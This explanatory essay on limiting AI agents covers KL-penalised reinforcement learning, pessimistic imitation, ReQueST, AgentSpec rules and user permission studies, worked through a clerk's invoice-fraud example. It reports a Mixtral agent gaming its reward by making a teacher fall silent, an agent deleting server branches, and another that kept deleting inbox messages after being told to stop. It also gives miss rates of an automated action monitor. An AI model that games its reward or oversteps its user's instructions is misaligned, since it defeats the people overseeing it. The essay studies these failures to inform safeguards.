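### Penalties for leaving the base policy

Developers of language models use a simpler method. They first train a model to predict text, which gives them a base policy β. They then train it further by reinforcement learning to earn a reward, and subtract a penalty for moving away from β. In symbols, the trained policy π maximises

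E[reward] − λ *D*(π ‖ β),

where *D* is the KL divergence and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Alternatively, developers can set a budget and require *D*(π ‖ β) to stay below it. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, describe this as the practice behind all the leading language models of the time.

If the base policy would produce an event with probability *p*, an agent must use at least ln(1/*p*) nats of its budget to make the event certain. A *nat* is the unit of information when logarithms are natural. With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can guarantee an event that had about one chance in 22,000, and with 20 nats, about one chance in 485 million. A 10% quantilizer uses at most ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. If the base policy would never produce an event, no budget is large enough to make it certain.

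Other measures of distance lack this last property. Total variation distance, for example, measures how much probability has moved between outcomes. If it is limited to 1%, an agent could still take an action that the base policy never takes, up to 1% of the time. Under such a limit, the only actions that become more likely are those with the highest expected reward, which are the ones the designers were worried about. Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens even if the base policy is a perfect copy of a trustworthy person.

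### Why a learned model of the user gives weak protection

In practice the base policy β is a model of the user's own policy τ, learned from a record of what the user did. Training makes *D*(τ ‖ β) small, and the penalty makes *D*(π ‖ β) small, where π is the agent's policy. The designer wants *D*(π ‖ τ) to be small, but the other two being small doesn't guarantee this.

Suppose a user never wipes the server, and the model gives her a 0.1% chance of doing so each day. The model is very good, with a divergence *D*(τ ‖ β) of only 0.001. An agent that behaves exactly like the model incurs no penalty, but it wipes the server about once every three years, so its divergence from the real user is infinite.

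Cohen and colleagues show that the gap can be large when the model is Bayesian (it weighs up every explanation of the user's behaviour) and starts with more weight on simpler explanations. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the behaviour. The proof goes roughly as follows.

1. Take any explanation that fits the record, such as "she checks each invoice against the order".
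2. Choose a simple event that has never happened, such as the arrival of an invoice in euros.
3. Construct a second explanation, in which she behaves as in the first until that event and afterwards does whatever earns the most reward.
4. The two explanations have made identical predictions so far, so nothing in the record counts against the second.
5. The second program is longer only by the instructions that describe the event, the reward and the search for a high-scoring policy. If these take *k* extra bits, it has at least 2^(−*k*) times the weight of the first.
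6. The model therefore reserves at least about that share of its probability for reward-seeking behaviour after the event.
7. Once the event occurs, the agent can seek reward for as long as it likes at a total cost of about *k* bits, or 0.7*k* nats.

The limit on the agent's total penalty for departing from the model of the user doesn't depend on how safe the user is or how long the agent keeps acting. Suppose the model gives a 1% probability to a clerk paying every euro invoice and a 99% probability to her paying half of them at random. An agent that earns reward for clearing invoices pays them all. After its first ten payments, the model's probability that the clerk pays every invoice rises to 91%, and further payments add almost nothing to the penalty. The total can never exceed ln 100, or 4.6 nats. It levels off because the model updates on the agent's payments as if the clerk had made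 them, a mistake that Ortega and colleagues call self-delusion. If the model ignored them as evidence, each payment would add about 0.7 nats, and 1,000 payments would add nearly 700.

A longer record helps surprisingly little. As the record grows, it includes more of the simple events, so the simplest event that has not yet happened takes more bits to describe. But that number of bits grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving car companies, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite their enormous datasets.

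The result is consistent with Cohen and Hutter's argument that imitation alone is probably safe from the worst outcomes. A program that only samples from the model will rarely produce behaviour that the model gives a one-in-a-million probability. The danger comes from an agent that searches for such behaviour because that behaviour earns more reward.

The theorem is about an ideal predictor that no computer can run, and real language models only loosely resemble it. It also assumes that the agent can find a strategy that earns nearly the highest possible reward, and it implies a danger only if such strategies are harmful. Experiments are needed to find out whether real models have a similar weakness.

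### A teacher who says nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested this with Mixtral, an openly available language model. Mixtral wrote a conversation between a teacher and a student. A trained agent then took over the teacher's part, with Mixtral as the base policy. After each of the student's replies, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1, based on a second program's rating of how positive the reply was. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process.

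The researchers first tried the usual fixed penalty but could not find a strength that worked. Once the agent discovered a rewarding strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning anything. They therefore gave the agent a fixed budget for the whole conversation, 20 nats in three runs and 10 nats in four. They discarded one of the 10-nat runs because its agent learned to earn much less reward than the others.

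The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and silence from the teacher tends to produce silence from the student. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent used much of it at the start to establish this pattern. Mixtral then predicted more silence, so the agent could continue using few more nats. It also switched from double to single line spacing to fit more empty replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, the agent used nearly all its budget trying to make the student's replies empty, but succeeded only some of the time.

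The researchers had another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compare pairs of conversations. The table shows how often it preferred the conversation whose teacher had stayed closer to the base policy.

| | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10-nat agent | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Base model against 20-nat agent | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 82.3% | 85.7% |

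With a budget of 10 nats, the agent should be able to make a behaviour certain only if it already had a probability of at least about 1 in 22,000. The researchers doubt that even one teacher in 22,000 would answer remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with repeated silence. They conclude that the agent probably stayed within 10 nats of the model but moved more than 10 nats away from the people whose writing the model had learned from. This is a reasonable guess, but they could not measure the agent's distance from those people.

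They also varied the length of the conversation while keeping the total budget the same. In longer conversations, empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20, even though the budget per token was smaller. A developer who looks only at the average divergence per token could therefore miss a permanent change of behaviour whose divergence from the base model occurs at the start.

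The experiment supports the theory's claim that a reward-seeking agent can push a predictive model into simple behaviour with little penalty. It does not test whether the most rewarding strategies are simple in general, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its reward. The experiment used one model, one task and a crude reward, and the resulting silent teacher was not catastrophic.

### From "wouldn't" to "mightn't"

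Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious base policy, the pessimistic imitator that asks its user for help when its models of her disagree. Because it gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models does, it never gives an action more probability than the user does, as long as the true model is among them. Moving away from this pessimistic model then costs at least as much as moving away from her:

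*D*(π ‖ pessimistic model) ≥ *D*(π ‖ user).

An agent that stays within a set limit on how far it departs from the model of the user therefore stays within the same limit for the real user. If the user would never do something, the agent can't do it either, however high the limit is set.

The paper sums up the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". When the first euro invoice arrives, one plausible explanation might be that the clerk pays all euro invoices, and another that she rejects them all. The lowest probability across the explanations is then zero for both paying and rejecting, so the agent has to ask her.

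Nobody yet knows how to build this imitator at a practical scale, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it as they tested Mixtral. Training several models and comparing them might be a start, but the researchers are reluctant to rely on that where a catastrophe is possible, because the models might all leave out the same explanation. They also concede that an agent kept this close to human behaviour will achieve less than a superhuman planner could, but they hope its performance will still be decently superhuman and not catastrophic.

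### The invoices, with a bound on harm

These proposals all measure how far the agent's recorded actions depart from the user's, and none of the works behind them covers a safeguard that is missing from the record. Applying their limits to the clerk who phones each supplier is therefore new, and the numbers are again invented.

Suppose a payment to a fraudster costs the firm £10,000. The clerk's record shows 960 payments and no losses, so a designer who estimates *c*(pay) from it gets zero. A quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/*q* times the base policy's, so the designer would calculate a limit of zero and conclude that a 10% quantilizer is safe. If the quantilizer's score rewards clearing invoices, it pays all 1,000, including the 40 frauds, and the firm loses £400,000.

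The proof of the limit uses the same *c*(*a*) on both sides of the inequality, but paying costs nothing when the clerk has phoned the supplier and £400 on average when nobody has (4% of £10,000). The inequality holds again if the designer measures the base policy's harm by having a program click "pay" 96% of the time without any calls. That program loses an average of £384 per invoice, so the base policy is no longer safe, and the limit for a 10% quantilizer is £3,840.

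No choice of *q* helps, since even at 100% the agent follows the matching rule, which pays nearly all the frauds.

Staying close to her clicks also discourages caution. She rejects only 4% of invoices, so a 10% quantilizer can reject at most 40% of them, whatever score it uses. The KL penalty is zero for an agent that pays and rejects at random with her frequencies, about 41 nats for one that pays all 1,000 invoices, and about 3,200 nats for one that rejects them all. An accurate model of her would also give zero probability to a "call supplier" button that she never clicks, so under either method the agent could not make the call that would have caught the frauds.

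The pessimistic imitator doesn't change this, because it too stays close only to her clicks.

Kosoy's scheme also uses the clerk's forecasts, but the clerk makes them assuming that she will carry on alone, with her phone. She might honestly report a 0.1% chance of paying a fraudster in the next hour, and the agent would conclude that five samples carry a risk of at most 0.5%. If ten invoices with new bank details arrive in that hour, even a single sample of her clicks has about a 32% chance of paying at least one fraudulent invoice. If she noticed that the agent was paying without calls, her reported chance of failure would jump and the agent could learn from it, but by then some of the money might already be gone.

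## Constraints stated by people instead of read from behaviour

The clerk knows why she phones suppliers, and the firm could ask her. If she explained that a letter with new bank details may be a fraud, the firm would have a constraint it could not learn from any number of recorded clicks. People can state constraints by judging examples of behaviour, by writing rules in advance, or by approving an agent's actions one at a time.

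### Judging behaviour before it happens

If an agent has to reach a dangerous state before a person can tell it that the state is dangerous, the warning comes too late. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) proposed a method, ReQueST, that asks people about behaviour that has not happened.

1. The program learns a simulator of its environment from recorded behaviour, such as random wandering or safe demonstrations.
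2. It uses the simulator to invent short sequences of behaviour, and the user labels each step good, neutral or unsafe.
3. Several neural networks learn to predict the user's labels.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 until the user is satisfied with the predictions. Only then does the agent act, using the simulator and the predicted labels to plan.

The program invents four kinds of sequence. It looks for behaviour on which the networks disagree, behaviour they rate highly (in case they are wrong), behaviour they rate as very bad, and behaviour unlike anything the user has labelled. It chooses each sequence τ to maximise

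*J*(τ) + λ log *p*(τ),

where *J* measures how well the sequence serves one of these purposes and *p* is its probability according to the simulator. A high λ keeps the questions realistic, while a low one permits strange questions that may reveal more.

In one test, an agent had to cross a square to reach a goal without entering a trap. During training it started beside the goal, far from the trap. Two comparison methods used feedback only on places the agent had visited, so they never learned about the trap. When the agent later started on the other side of the square, their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST used feedback on imaginary positions all over the square. It recognised every unsafe position, and its agent never entered the trap. That agent reached the goal roughly 60–80% of the time, according to a chart in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*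 (Leike and Reddy, 2019). ReQueST also beat the comparison methods in a car-racing game, where the agent had to stay off the grass.

In another experiment, with handwritten digits, the training environment contained only 5 to 9 and the test environment only 0 to 4. ReQueST did much better than the comparison methods because it could generate images of the missing digits and request feedback on them. But Reddy and colleagues had trained its image generator on all ten digits. A generator trained only on 5 to 9 would have had trouble producing the missing ones.

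The users in these experiments were programs that always gave the correct label. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tried the method with real people. An agent had to collect three apples on a platform without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors explored the platform for a total of 160 hours to provide data for the agent's simulator. One contractor then spent 10 hours watching simulated clips and drawing a curve of how well the agent was doing at each moment.

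The resulting agent collected two apples on average. A standard reinforcement learning agent collected all three, but fell more than 900 times while learning, even in the best case. Counting the contractors' own falls, ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer. Rahtz and colleagues assume that people can recognise a state that is unsafe or about to become so, but they point out that some tasks give little warning. For example, a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor goes from safe to unsafe almost instantly.

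Paying an invoice gives even less warning, since it takes one click and the fraud does not show on the screen. If the firm built the simulator from the clerk's record, it would show the agent paying an invoice with new bank details, without any call, and the money arriving safely. The clerk might well label that "good".

She might object that nobody had phoned, but she cannot say so with the three labels, even though it would be the most useful thing she could tell the firm. If she marked every payment to a new account as unsafe, the agent would stop making them, and 960 genuine suppliers would go unpaid. The method still has an advantage over copying her clicks, because a question gives her a chance to mention the call if somebody is listening.

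### The form of a written rule

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a small language for writing rules that limit what an agent does. In its opening example, a user tells an agent to send $100 to Bob, who is the user's son, but the user may later know other Bobs. The rule for this example has three parts.

- Trigger: the agent is about to make a transfer.
- Check: the recipient is not a family member.
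- Enforce: ask the user to confirm.

The language model that runs the agent proposes an action, and separate software pauses it before it happens. If the action matches a rule's trigger and all the rule's conditions are true, the software enforces the rule by stopping the agent, asking the user, carrying out a different action or making the model reconsider. The check is ordinary program code, so it still runs even if the model no longer takes the rule into account.

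An agent usually has many rules, and they may conflict. *Agentao* (2026) describes a function that takes the tool, its inputs, the current state and the policy, and returns allow, prompt or deny. The function applies some prohibitions before the ordinary rules, so that a broad permission such as "allow all payments under £5,000" cannot override them.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on a simulated household robot. Without rules, the robot carried out hazardous instructions, such as pouring water onto a laptop, up to 79% of the time, depending on the category of hazard. With rules, it carried out none in any of the ten categories, and the share of safe tasks it completed fell slightly, from 58.6% to 54.3%. The researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the hazards in the test, so the result shows that rules can stop dangers their author knows about. When a language model wrote the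 rules after seeing some examples, they caught about 71% of the hazards.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a test of a less rigid approach. In auto mode, a second language model checks the riskier actions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against more than twenty written prohibitions and what the user asked for. The check blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from Anthropic's staff, and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. This is a good result for work that would otherwise go unchecked, although 52 is a small sample. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review with the check where the stakes are high.

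### Rules written by ordinary users

People outside the software industry may find it hard to write good rules for an agent. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 of them to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the user's requests.

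One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only the cases that an automated check passed to them. A third group first wrote rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Approve every action | Automated check | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
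| Unrequested actions approved when the agent asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Requests for approval per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The group with rules had the weakest protection, mainly because 114 of its 140 rules were "ask". These rules postponed the decision, and participants then usually approved the action. Even for private data, where "never" would have blocked no useful action, 23 of 35 people chose "ask". The "never" rules they did write blocked 11 actions that the user's tasks required.

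Only the difference from the group that approved every action was statistically reliable. The participants also had no money or private data at stake, and they had to cover a whole day with four very broad rules. Yan could not determine why the group with rules approved more often. But the study shows that people who are given a way to write rules may not use it to decide anything.

### Confirmation before irreversible actions

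A firm could let an agent do ordinary work freely and require confirmation only for actions that cannot be undone. The agent would then ask fewer questions, and only where a mistake would be permanent.

The software first has to recognise which actions are irreversible. Yan tested a language model that sorted software tools by their likely consequences, using their names, descriptions and accepted inputs. Under a simulated ban on each type of action, the model let through 14% of the tools it should have blocked and blocked 4% of those it should have allowed. The model did not check what a tool was about to do in a particular case.

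Suppose a user keeps one copy of each document on her laptop and another on a server. A rule that requires confirmation for every deletion produces many pointless questions, while a rule that checks only the laptop may miss the deletion that destroys the last copy. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a partial solution. The automated check receives the current status of the files before a command that could discard unsaved programming work, so it can determine what would be lost.

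The software also needs a safe default for when nobody is there to answer. When Anthropic's Claude Code runs unattended with no other mode set, it refuses any action that needs approval unless the user has approved it in advance, for example through a rule. For actions the user can undo, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel. Full confirmation would then be needed only for the rest.

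### The deleted branches

Programmers keep separate lines of work, called branches, on their own computers and on a shared server. Anthropic's internal incident log includes a case where its agent deleted branches from the server after misinterpreting an instruction. In the version Anthropic adapted for publication, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer, so a careful colleague would have asked before deleting any from the server.

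The company blames overeagerness, meaning that the agent was trying to help but took initiative the user had not intended. This first-hand account comes from people with access to the log, but it is short and omits how many branches the agent deleted, whether anyone recovered them, and how the agent's training contributed. The agent might have learned from recordings of programmers that left out their checks, or it might equally have misunderstood "old branches". The published evidence is not enough to tell which explanation is right, so the case shows the need for a check before deletion but does not show that missing data caused the mistake.

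Yan concludes that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced limit, citing a *Fast Company* report about a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. The case supports Yan's conclusion but does not show why the agent ignored her. It may have lost the instruction, misread it or decided that it did not apply. In all three cases, a rule enforced by separate software would have blocked the deletions until she confirmed them.

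### What an approval is worth

Asking users to confirm actions means relying on their observed behaviour again, because each approval is a click that someone can count and copy. Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests according to Anthropic's earlier account, and 97% according to its August 2026 announcement. The higher approval rate does not establish that at least 97% of what the agent proposes is safe.

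Suppose that 1% of an agent's requests are dangerous. A perfectly careful user approves the other 99%, while a user who approves everything without reading approves 100%. Their approval rates are almost the same, although only the careful user stops the dangerous actions.

What matters is how often people refuse the dangerous requests. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers, whose work included one request that the researchers had replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. If users catch that share of dangerous requests and approve all the safe ones, the proportion of dangerous actions among those they approve is

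(0.01 × 0.864) / (0.99 + 0.01 × 0.864) ≈ 0.87%.

Their approval reduced the danger only from 1% to 0.87%. The automated check caught 89% of the same commands, which would reduce the danger to about 0.11%.

These are the company's own figures, published to justify making the automated check the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than someone whose own files were at risk. But they also became less attentive as they worked, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This agrees with older research on browser warnings, which, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), shows that repeated exposure can make people pay less attention.

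Attentive users may also lack the information they need to judge an agent's request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request did not tell the user enough, for example because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. Some reports had both problems. A user who approves a routine-looking setup script can authorise anything the script contains.

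People seem to consider some questions more carefully than others. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Plans may give people more to disagree with, but a firm that wants a considered answer should probably ask fewer, larger questions.

An approval can also reflect a preference that changes with the moment. In Yan's study, participants said beforehand that the agent should never take certain actions, but when it later asked for permission in 56 of these cases, they approved 24. Treating those approvals as evidence of what participants considered safe would contradict what they had said minutes earlier.

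### Predicting the user's approvals

If users tire of answering, a program could learn to answer for them. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people whether an assistant should share various kinds of personal data in hypothetical situations. They trained a model on the answers of 181 of them, using each person's earlier decisions and those of people with similar preferences.

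The model predicted 85.1% of the decisions correctly. A program that always allowed sharing would have scored 69%, because the person had allowed it in 5,244 of 7,563 cases. The model's advantage is clearer in the cases the person had refused, where it wrongly granted permission 15.2% of the time and the other program would do so every time. The model also refused 14.8% of what the person had allowed. Applied to the whole set, these rates mean roughly 350 unwanted disclosures and 780 unnecessary refusals.

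An unwanted disclosure is worse than a mistaken refusal because it cannot be taken back, while a refusal may only mean that the user has to type in a passport number. Wu and colleagues can make the model more cautious by using only its most confident predictions. Its accuracy then rises to 94.4%, but it covers only about a quarter of the decisions, and the user has to make the rest. They also counted only answers of "always" or "never" share, which left out cases where people wanted to decide each time.

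Even perfect predictions would show only what the user would approve. If the agent asked the clerk to approve every payment to a new account, she would phone each supplier first, and her approvals would match her original clicks, again with no record of the calls. A model trained on these approvals would approve the frauds too.

The firm could make the same mistake without training anything. A manager who saw that the clerk approved 96% of requests might decide that checking them wasted the clerk's time and let the agent pay without asking. Similarly, 62% of Claude Code users have bypassed their own permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands.

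Yan suggests a narrower shortcut that turns repeated approvals for one recipient into a standing permission for that recipient. This could work for invoices if "recipient" means an account number the clerk has confirmed, but if it means the supplier's name, a fraudster could exploit the permission just by sending a letter in that name.

### The rule the invoices need

The firm can write the clerk's practice as a rule that payments to changed details require confirmation through a known number. In AgentSpec's format, the rule might look like this.

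| Part | Invoice rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The agent is about to pay an invoice. |
| Check | The account differs from the last one confirmed for this supplier, and the firm has no record of the supplier confirming the new one in a call to a number the firm held before the change. |
| Enforce | Hold the payment and pass the invoice to the clerk. |

Under the rule, the agent holds all 1,000 invoices until the clerk has called, then pays the 960 genuine ones. The 960 old payments counted against the rule when a program tried to infer constraints from demonstrations, but they do not here, because the firm did not take the rule from the record. The agent also does not need to be uncertain before it hands over a case.

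The words "known number" are essential because a fraudulent letter will probably include its own phone number, and whoever answers it will confirm the new account. *ActGov* (2026) notes more generally that the same input may be harmless when the user provides it and malicious when it comes from an untrusted email. *AgentCap* (2026) describes a check that could enforce this distinction. The policy's author marks some sources as trusted and others as untrusted, and the software accepts a value from an untrusted source only if it also appears independently in a trusted one. The number on the letter would pass only if the supplier's file already contained it.

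The rule also has the condition "confirmed before paid", so the software must remember what happened before the payment. *Tether* (2026) gives an example of a similar policy, which forbids an agent to upload a file that it copied from a sensitive one and has not rewritten since. *AgentCap* likewise checks that the agent has met any prerequisites before it may use a tool.

The agent must then be able to make the call or verify that someone else made it. AgentSpec's rules can start another action, which could in principle be a phone call, but the agent would have to understand the answer and the firm would have to trust its report. Leaving the call to the clerk is simpler. The phone system can show that she rang the right number, and she can enter the supplier's answer. An "approve" button alone would not be enough, because she could press it without calling. If the agent can neither make the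 call nor verify it, the rule prevents fraud only by holding every payment to a changed account.

The clerk will still spend about 67 hours on the 1,000 calls, at four minutes an invoice. A manager who sees only her clicks may think the rule achieves too little for that time and remove it.

Above all, somebody has to know that the call matters. The clerk may never mention it because it seems obvious to her, and a programmer who has only the record has no reason to ask. Fuller recording might reveal the calls, but a person would still have to decide that they were a safeguard and not a courtesy. The rule also covers only the danger its author had in mind. The clerk would probably phone about an invoice from a new supplier too, but the rule as worded may miss a fraudster who invents one, because there is no earlier account to compare.
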